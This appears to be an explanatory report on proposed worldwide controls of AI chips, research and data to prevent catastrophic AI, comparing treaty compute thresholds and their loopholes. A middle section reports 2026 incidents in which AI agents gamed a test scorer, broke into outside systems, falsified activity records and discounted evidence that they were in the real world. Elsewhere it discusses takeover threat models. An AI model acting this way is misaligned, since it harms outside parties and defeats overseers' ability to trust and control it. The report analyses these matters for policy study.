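# Global regulation of data, computing power, algorithms and networks to prevent catastrophic AI: what it would take and whether it is feasible

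## Why some people want worldwide control of AI's ingredients

Some people want international rules on the ingredients of advanced artificial intelligence: data, computing power, algorithms and the networks that connect computers. They fear that a sufficiently capable AI could escape human control and cause a global catastrophe, possibly human extinction. They want governments to stop anyone, in any country, from building such a system until researchers know how to make it safe. No regime of this kind exists. Some critics think the danger is imaginary, and one of them, the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller, adds that controlling AI this way would mean controlling all of computing.

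The feared systems are called artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI usually means an AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, though researchers dispute the definition. Superintelligence means an AI substantially better than people at all of them.

### What goes into a modern AI

An ordinary program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote, but the developers of a modern AI write comparatively few. They set up a neural network, a very large mathematical formula full of adjustable numbers called weights, and have computers find values for them. A leading model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

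Finding the weights is called training. To train a language model, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and has it predict the next word. The program measures the error, adjusts every weight very slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later rounds, the model is trained on tasks such as writing software, and the program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

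All this takes a great deal of computing power, or compute, which is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common specialised AI chip, can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision typical of training. At that speed, one chip would need about 128 years to train the model, and a thousand chips would need about 47 days. Training takes longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. This is why developers use data centres with thousands of chips wired together.

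Algorithms include the design of the neural network and the procedure for training it. Better algorithms or better data can produce the same ability with less compute. Developers can therefore partly substitute one ingredient for another, which weakens any rule that limits only one of them.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and running the finished model is called inference. Producing one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation used in training. The weights are a very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. If the developer publishes the file, the model is called "open-weight", and the release can't be undone. If the developer doesn't publish the weights, they stay on its machines and users reach the model over a network.

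Engineers don't write goals or rules of conduct into an AI model's weights, and they can't simply read them there afterwards. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that engineers in effect grow these systems, and cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that people understand maybe three percent of what happens inside them.

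### The argument in four steps

The case for worldwide coverage goes roughly like this.

1. An AGI or superintelligence outside human control could cause a catastrophe anywhere. The machine need not be malicious. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field, set out an argument by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom: more resources help with almost any goal, and so does staying in operation. A capable system pursuing some quite ordinary goal would therefore tend to gather resources, copy itself and break into other computers, whoever got hurt. Software also spreads fast. The Slammer worm, a far simpler program, infected over 90% of the machines vulnerable to it within ten minutes.

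2. Nobody can reliably make such a system safe. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still talk models past their safeguards, and models exploit loopholes in the tests that score them and lie to users, against their developers' best efforts. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI made a similar admission in 2026, which Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes: no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to act as its makers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

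3. One lax country is enough. If the United States stopped alone, Scher and colleagues estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped and let everyone else carry on, the next developer would arrive in perhaps a couple of years.

4. Prevention therefore has to reach every country. Inspectors cannot see an idea, but they can see factories and data centres. Miotti notes that one Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the lithography machines the work requires. Hence the interest in ingredients.

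Preventing catastrophe may not require stopping every dangerous AGI worldwide. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, must either be safe or be unable to do considerable harm, which leaves room for defence against the rest. Some of the writers in their survey hoped that well-behaved AGIs would police the bad ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that this works only if most of the police are safe, which again requires someone to make a safe AGI. The case for a worldwide ban therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can do this. If that claim is false, or true for only a few more years, a ban seems to demand a great deal for a short delay.

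The speed of AI development matters too. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a "soft takeoff", in which AI surpasses people slowly enough for them to keep correcting it, from a "hard" one, in which a system takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Governments could notice a dangerous project in a lax country and respond during a soft takeoff, but they would need to stop it before a hard one began.

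Supporters argue that even a 10% risk of disaster is too high, because no other industry would be allowed to run one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at everything. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of the field, has put the risk at 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10 to 25%. The supporters' argument seems right if these estimates are meaningful, but they are personal judgements about an event with no precedent. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves concluded, from the wide disagreement over when AGI would arrive, that expertise in AI does not make people reliable at forecasting it.

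### From review boards to a ban

The idea is much older than the technology, and Sotala and Yampolskiy trace it to Samuel Butler, the Victorian novelist, who called for war to the death against machines. Their survey, first published in December 2014, gathers regulation proposals from a time when, they say, mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat. One proposal was a treaty under which a body of experts would decide when a line of research had reached a "reasonable level of concern", and states would then have to regulate or suspend it. Carl Shulman suggested that early AI systems could sift the results of mass surveillance to check that nobody was building a more advanced one. Anthony Berglas wanted to outlaw faster processors and destroy existing ones, but later decided this could not work. The essayist Gwern Branwen observed that progress in computing depends on a few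 expensive chip factories, which governments could regulate easily and nobody could build in secret. Today's chip-centred proposals start from much the same observation.

Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation but did not claim to know the best form of it. They thought it had to be global, since "the non-cooperation of even a single nation might lead to catastrophe". They rejected giving up the technology altogether, because no society had ever permanently abandoned anything with so many uses. They also relayed a worry, which now seems apt, that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik" made the prospect obvious, when there might be too little time left to negotiate a treaty.

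Fear of catastrophic AI became mainstream in 2023, when capable chatbots were in wide use. Leading researchers and the heads of the three most advanced AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of recommendations to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in 2023, called for a global moratorium on training AI above a fixed amount of compute. Under the proposal, a single international institution could exceed that limit, but only once it had evidence of safety. Miotti dismissed the companies' voluntary safety policies because they let development continue until an auditor proves danger, whereas other high-risk industries have to prove safety first.

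The October 2025 statement left out the technical detail and drew a wider coalition. Tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both backed the prohibition.

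In 2026 the companies partly joined in. On June 4 Anthropic published a report, *When AI Builds Itself*, warning that AI systems might design and train their own successors within two years. The company wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) quotes and disputes this statement. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) questioned the company's motives, pointing out that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a share offering at close to a trillion dollars only days before the report.

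An open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in the summer. Pacing is a weaker demand than a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth's comparison, in which a pause means stepping on the brakes and pacing means declining to bolt a rocket engine to the car. Mowshowitz reads most of the signatories as wanting AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, so they shouldn't all be counted as supporters of a ban. But rivals can trust each other to keep to a pace only if they can check what others are training, so pacing would need some of the same machinery as a ban.

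### Mueller's objections

Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects the first step of the argument. The project released the paper in May 2024 and summarized it in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024). The *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the paper in 2025. Mueller has three objections.

Nobody has defined the "general" in general intelligence. Machines do well at particular tasks, and mastering more of them does not add up to a further faculty like a human mind's. Sotala and Yampolskiy partly concede this, reporting that attempts to draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI have failed. This is a serious problem for legislators, because a law has to specify what it forbids. The case for worrying is less affected, because it depends on what a system can do, such as break into computers or carry out AI research. A machine that merely worked at twice human speed and could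 copy itself would have large advantages, whatever it was called.

Mueller also charges the pessimists with anthropomorphism. They credit machines with aims and a will to survive, which are traits of living things. The usual reply is that the argument concerns behaviour only. A chess program wants nothing, yet it defends its queen, because losing the queen makes winning less likely. I̶t̶ 

does not follow that trained systems will in fact grab resources or resist being switched off. That is an empirical question, and when Mueller wrote there was little evidence on it from outside the laboratory.

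The remaining objection is that the pessimists confuse intelligence with physical power. However well an AI reasons, it runs on chips and electricity that people own and can cut off. Sotala and Yampolskiy list ways a system might get around this through people and networks, such as earning money and renting more computers, taking over machines connected to the internet, or becoming so useful that nobody dares to turn it off. It is hard to say how far any of these would get before someone intervened. Supporters of worldwide control accept that AI depends on hardware, which is why they want to regulate chips.

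### The incidents of 2026

Mueller also claimed that the kind of misbehaviour the pessimists describe had not appeared outside laboratories, but events in 2026 have made that claim harder to defend.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, could exploit flaws in software. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the testing organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another began using a shared message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so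 that they could pass tasks they could not solve. Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others. About 7% of the activity records that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications by the agents.

Anthropic reported four incidents of its own. In each, the company had told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the real internet. In the worst case, the model published a malicious software package in a public repository, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security firm's database. In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures. It withdrew that view in September after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real. When researchers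 replayed the worst case with stronger hints that the setting was real, the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

All of this happened during tests, and a defender of Mueller could call it laboratory misbehaviour that spread outside the lab, but the companies affected were real. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had also documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents acted against their users' intentions. METR was studying agents that AI companies were already using internally, which is closer to ordinary use and harder to reconcile with Mueller's claim.

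People who accept these facts disagree about what they mean. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI neglected basic engineering, and that talk of autonomous machines excuses the company while advertising its product. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed* (Klonick, 2026) argues that such hype pushes regulators towards the wrong fixes. By contrast, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote that compared with the incidents of six months earlier, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a post quoted in Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

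Khlaaf is right that better isolation would probably have prevented the break-ins, and Anthropic agrees about its own cases. But poor isolation explains only how the agents could get out, not why they kept going, and Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. The incidents are therefore fairly strong evidence that developers cannot yet make their systems reliably safe. They also weaken Mueller's point about goals, since the agents persistently pursued a score in ways nobody intended, whether or not "goal" is the right word.

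These incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Anthropic found no coordination between agents in its four cases, no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did coordinate and tamper with records, but they did so to get a passing mark. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout, so someone could have unplugged the machines as a last resort.

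Public knowledge of the attack may be incomplete. OpenAI limited the METR investigation to a short period around the attack, a restriction that The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* criticises. There were also so many records that the investigators had to rely on AI models to read much of them, including one that had taken part in the hack. The investigators noticed no specific case of that model lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have caught it.

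## Deciding what to cover and where to set the limit

Before governments could inspect or ban anything, they would have to decide which of AI's ingredients to regulate and how much of each people may use freely. These choices depend on each other. A low limit on computing power stops a greater number of dangerous projects, but it also brings more machines and people under supervision.

### Does governing AI mean governing all computing?

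Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that "AI" is a poor name for what governments are trying to govern. In Mueller's view, what people call AI is a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, digitised data and software. A chatbot depends on all four. Progress in AI has followed improvements in all of them, and scientists knew as early as the 1940s that computing could lead to automation and machine learning. Mueller therefore sees no clear line between ordinary computing and AI.

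Without such a line, a government that sets out to govern AI in general would need comprehensive rules for data, controls on making and selling semiconductors, effective internet governance, regulation of cloud providers, and regulation of how people write and distribute software. That amounts to governing all computing. It would affect everyone who uses a computer to some degree, by reducing free expression, competition and the freedom to try out new applications. Mueller also doubts that anyone could do it, because states compete for power and none has authority over the whole ecosystem. He thinks many current proposals are unworkable, or need such extraordinary concentrations of power that they could backfire on the people proposing them.

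A law covering everything called AI, including hiring software, faked videos and chess programs, would reach into most of computing, which is a strong argument against regulating so broadly. But advocates of a ban want to prevent a small class of systems that nobody has built yet, and they may not need to control chips, networks, data and software all at once to do that. If a superintelligence requires all four, withholding any one of them is enough. AI's dependence on all four therefore partly supports the case for a ban, as long as developers can't make up for a shortage of one with more of another. They can to some extent, and much of the dispute is about how far.

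The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives Mueller some support. They define AI as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action, and they concede that this is possibly too broad, since it should not apply to spellcheckers. They chose a broad definition because, if a treaty banned only machine learning, researchers might quickly develop a new method that it didn't cover. Their draft also forbids unauthorised sales to countries outside the treaty of any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. For people in those countries, this would come close to control of computing in general.

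### The case for controlling chips

The main reply to worries like Mueller's is that computing power is far easier to control than the other ingredients. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), written by 19 researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argues that AI chips have four useful properties.

Chips are detectable in large numbers. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, such as one Amazon announced, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, and its builders need permits and a great deal of money. Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Two users can't use the same capacity at the same time, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s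 and failed.

The remaining properties are that chips are quantifiable and that few firms make them. Officials can count chips and look up their speed, but they can't measure a researcher's talent this way. Besides the near-monopolies of TSMC and ASML, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. New competitors cannot appear quickly, since the lithography machines alone took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

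Sastry and colleagues rated each ingredient, and the finished model, on all four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentration of supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

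These ratings are judgements, and the researchers admit that their focus on deep learning, which uses unusually large amounts of compute, biases the analysis towards chips. Still, the ordering seems right for the way companies build AI now. It also suggests a way to keep the rules narrow. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and all computing unrelated to AI.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre similarly argues in chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that checking compliance with a worldwide cap on AI computation would need the cooperation of only a handful of large companies, because the supply chain for AI chips is so narrow. He expects little effect on most computer buyers, since advanced AI runs on quite different hardware. However, he adds in a footnote that within a country such a system would look a lot like nationalising computation, because the government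 would have so much say over how people used it. He considers this much safer than a merger of governments and AI companies, but Mueller would presumably count it among the concentrations of power he warns about.

Controlling chips also requires knowing how they are used. A satellite image may reveal a data centre, but not which programs are running inside. Most data centres handle both AI and other work, so their owners would have to monitor their customers and report on them. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this raises privacy concerns even if the rules exempt home computers.

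### Why advocates add rules on research and data

Research is much harder to police than chips, and restricting it offends most people's principles more. The reason to restrict it anyway is that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, by a factor of about three each year on the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A limit on chips alone would therefore have to keep falling until it reached consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try.

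So they would restrict research largely to keep the chip rules narrow. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. If governments succeeded in limiting what these people work on, they could leave everyone else's computers alone. The limits would be a real burden on a small group, and the plan would fail if the research continued in secret.

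The rules would cover data for the same reason. Scher and colleagues count selecting and generating data among the methods used to create frontier models. Developers planning a medium-sized training run would have to give all their training data and code to inspectors, who would check that the run used only approved techniques. Existing models need a rule too, because people have already downloaded the weights of many powerful models, and a ban on new training does not cover improvements to those.

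So far the regime covers chips, some research, the data behind larger training runs, and changes to existing models. That is a fair part of Mueller's list, but only a small part of each item. Whether it must cover more of each depends on where the limit is set. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares treaty proposals on the principle that any computing capacity sufficient to violate the agreement must be under control. If a violation takes 100,000 AI chips, the principle covers only some very large data centers. If a gaming computer is enough, it covers nearly everyone, which would make Mueller right.

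### The limits in the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. These two countries would form its Executive Council, each with a veto, and other states might later join the council. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, supervise training and propose changes to the rules.

The treaty defines artificial superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the parties presume that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Officials would need to establish only how much computation someone had used. This largely avoids Mueller's complaint that nobody can define general intelligence, but the ban also covers a lot of harmless work.

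The rules are as follows.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and supervision |
| Training run below 10²² FLOP | No approval or supervision |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

Before starting a training run in the supervised range, a developer would submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could demand copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if the model's abilities looked worrying. It could also grant exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP, unless a member of the Executive Council objected.

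Some of the draft's provisions block obvious ways around the limit. Chips run faster when they work with less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that low-precision operations should count for less, but the draft counts them in full. Splitting up a cluster doesn't help much either, because chips count together if they are in one place, have links faster than 25 gigabits a second (ordinary internet connections are slower), or work on the same job. Scher and colleagues also limit a cluster's total memory to that of 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes, to hinder training spread across many small sites.

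These limits are well below current practice. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit for new training, and OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took five times the limit. GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train new ones on that scale.

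Many future training runs would fall in the supervised range, and each would need approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. Epoch AI knew of 11 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024. Almost half of the 81 had downloadable weights, and most of those took between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI warns that its projections for thresholds this far below the frontier could miss three-quarters of published models.

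Treaties have set limits below existing levels before. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied its file. The draft therefore leaves existing models in use and limits only their further training.

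### What sixteen chips can do

The limit on unmonitored clusters has to be low enough that people can't use them to break the training rules undetected.

One H100 performs at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so sixteen perform 1.58 × 10¹⁶. In practice training might run at half that speed, which gives 7.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Dividing each limit by this figure gives the time a 16-chip cluster would need to reach it:

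| Limit | Seconds | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (supervision begins) | 1.26 × 10⁶ | About 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (cap on further training) | 1.26 × 10⁷ | About 5 months |
| 10²⁴ FLOP (ban on new training) | 1.26 × 10⁸ | About 4 years |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times, 7.3 days for 10²² FLOP and two years for 10²⁴, because they assume 8-bit precision, at which an H100 runs twice as fast. Either way, someone with sixteen chips could, within weeks and unnoticed, finish a run that needed supervision, but reaching the banned level would be impractical.

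The cap on further training looks much weaker. Five months, or about two and a half at 8-bit precision, is a short wait. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a modest company could give a powerful open-weight model a forbidden amount of extra training without owning a cluster that the treaty covers. It might not even need a forbidden run, because the articles on training cap each run separately and don't say how to add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could try a series of runs that each stayed below 10²² FLOP. A final text would presumably close that gap, but inspectors would still have trouble seeing what happened on unmonitored chips. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight H100s, which would only double the wait.

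Larger hidden clusters also threaten the main ban. With 256 chips, the four years shrink to three months. At the same price per chip, these would cost about $8 million, which many companies and nearly all governments could afford. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They set the limit at 16 chips partly because lower limits looked increasingly infeasible.

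### Higher caps, or a single laboratory

Aguirre would set the limits far higher. As a starting point, he proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP and the speed of the system producing it at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The speed cap equals roughly 100,000 H100s running at full speed, and the speed threshold for reporting equals roughly 1,000. A cluster running constantly at the speed cap would reach the cap on total computation in about four months.

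Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, described in more detail the kind of single exempt institution that Miotti also recommended to the British summit. Member states would forbid training outside MAGIC above a set amount of computation, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP, and would have cloud companies block larger runs. A footnote describes a possible version with two limits, a "Frontier Threshold" that triggers oversight and a higher "Horizon Threshold" above which training is prohibited by default. Scher and colleagues adopted essentially the same two-threshold structure two years later.

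*A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and others, has a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. Miotti thus has his name on two plans whose limits differ by a factor of a thousand. The four proposals compare like this:

| | Scher and colleagues | Hausenloy and colleagues | Aguirre | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban (FLOP) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴, except at MAGIC | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
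| Oversight begins (FLOP) | 10²² | Lower line, no figure | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| Speed ban (FLOP per second) | None | None | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁹ |
| Oversight begins (FLOP per second) | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) | None | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁷ |

The gap between these numbers matters in practice. A cluster just small enough to escape Aguirre's reporting rule could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in 23 days at half speed. Scher and colleagues would treat that run as an attempt to build superintelligence.

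The proposals differ mainly because they are meant to prevent different things. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Aguirre wants his caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and he accepts that caps this high probably won't prevent an AGI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies mostly on legal liability and licensing to address that risk. He would also support the stricter *A Narrow Path*, but expects it to need more political will.

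High caps are easier to accept and enforce, but they may come too late. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP in February 2025 because it was more than anyone had yet used to train an AI. Grok 4, released that July, took about half as much. Epoch AI finds that the compute used for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means it doubles about every five months. The trend may not have continued so smoothly, because a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 GPUs, according to an Epoch researcher interviewed in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and companies also need their chips for serving customers and running experiments. Many developers do not publish enough for outsiders to tell whether the trend has continued.

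The advantage of MAGIC is that someone can work on safer advanced AI while everyone else waits. It would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, try to make them more understandable and predictable, and move to more capable ones only after proving the earlier ones safe. But this depends on secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues point out that MAGIC might learn to get the same ability from a smaller network, and that anyone who obtained the method could apply it to the largest existing models. A leak from the one permitted laboratory could therefore undo much of the moratorium. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would agree to the plan.

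### What a limit on training misses

Some governments already use training thresholds, though only to trigger duties such as risk assessment and reporting. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in an American executive order, which has since been revoked. Neither imposes any duties on inference, the running of a finished model.

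This matters because a developer can get better results from a model without more training. The model can work through a problem in many more steps before answering, or produce hundreds of attempts from which a program picks the best. Developers can also connect it to software tools and a lasting memory so that it can carry out long tasks. Ansari suggests that an ability which would need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10²⁴ in one that spends more computation on each answer. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the reduction surely varies from task to task. If a reduction of this size were typical, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would permit abilities that people associate with much larger models.

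Ansari, drawing on earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos, lists four ways around a training threshold: heavy inference, fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding a trained model into a bigger one. The draft by Scher and colleagues covers the last three reasonably well, since any training of a model that predates the agreement is subject to the 10²³ FLOP cap, but it does much less about inference. Aguirre's speed limit does apply to running models, but at the equivalent of 100,000 H100s it would constrain only enormous systems.

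Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They say governments would also have to control inference, which would be more invasive, if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe when run or automate much of AI research. They wrote this in November 2025. Seven months later, Anthropic warned that AI systems might design their own successors within two years, so this condition no longer looks remote.

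It is unclear what those controls would be. Ansari rated twenty possible mechanisms for governing inference and found that companies already use the underlying technology for fifteen of them. But none was adequate against a technically capable state that ran the model itself. This supports the view that a ban has to come before the dangerous models exist, because a later ban might not work, however strict its training limit.

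Compute limits also leave a gap for small, specialised systems. Sastry and colleagues note that some of these need far less compute than frontier models but could still pose major risks, for example in military use, and they expect governments to need other tools for them. A low FLOP limit would incidentally catch a few such systems, but it mainly protects against large, general ones.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British approaches all rely on training figures that developers report themselves. None of these governments has an independent technical way to check them. A treaty between rivals could hardly work if it relied on unverified figures, so the stricter proposals rely heavily on inspection.

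### Setting a limit without knowing what is dangerous

Nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a catastrophic AI. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. If regulators wait to test the finished model, a dangerous system may already exist. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, contrast AI with aviation, where engineers can calculate risk from long records of known failures. AI has no such record, and a test for known dangers can miss an unknown one. They therefore settle for compute as an indirect measure that officials can apply before training.

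One way to set the limit is to start from what has proved harmless and leave a margin. Scher and colleagues note that models trained with around 10²² FLOP have seemed harmless so far, so they would leave runs below that level unrestricted. They expect models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP to be safe with 2025 algorithms, and they start the ban there to allow for better algorithms. They have no evidence that DeepSeek-R1, trained with four times that amount, was a catastrophic danger. But they would rather lose some useful AI to a limit that is too low than risk catastrophe with one that is too high.

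That reasoning is sensible if the risk is anywhere near the 10% that many researchers give. But it doesn't establish a particular limit, and someone more worried could use it to defend 10²³ or 10²² FLOP. In practice, the limit also depends on what inspectors can enforce and how much inconvenience the public will put up with. Scher and colleagues describe many of their figures as guesses that need further study.

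The limit also has to change as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts meet regularly to revise it, using a broad set of ability tests. If a new model matched an older one's scores with a quarter of the compute, for example, the panel might cut the limit to a quarter of its previous level. The tests would only need to show how much ability a given amount of compute now produces, not detect danger directly. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests to use, and they want a substantial safety margin because such tests are imprecise. The draft treaty's supervised range would help here, since inspectors would regularly see what medium-sized runs could achieve.

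Politics may be a bigger obstacle than measurement. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the director-general can change a limit immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either the United States or China could therefore block a reduction by withholding consent. This seems like the wrong default if safety requires the limit to keep falling. If the limit instead fell automatically each year unless both countries agreed to suspend the cut, a country that wanted to keep the limit unchanged would have to persuade the other.

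Aguirre expects that a fixed cap on computing speed will cover smaller and smaller clusters as chips improve, and eventually perhaps single processors. Governments could then raise the cap and accept more powerful unmonitored machines, or keep it fixed and supervise a growing number of ordinary machines.

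## Finding, tracking and inspecting the chips

To enforce any limit, governments would need to know where the world's AI chips were and what they were computing. Under an appendix to the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government would search its own territory for clusters above the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the other parties would check that it had not missed or hidden any. This check matters most between the United States and China, because the agreement could collapse if either suspected the other of a secret project.

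### How many chips there are and who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of this capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*.

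The chips are also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Cooperation between those two governments would cover the roughly four-fifths of the world's AI compute located on their soil.

The stock of AI chips is growing fast. The capacity that companies add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship about 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, probably more than all companies had sold by the end of 2025. A register of new chips would therefore cover most of the world's capacity within a year or two, but each year of delay adds millions of chips that regulators would later have to find.

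H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic speed, but running AI agents also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A register that recorded only arithmetic speed would miss part of what newer chips can do.

### Finding chips already in use

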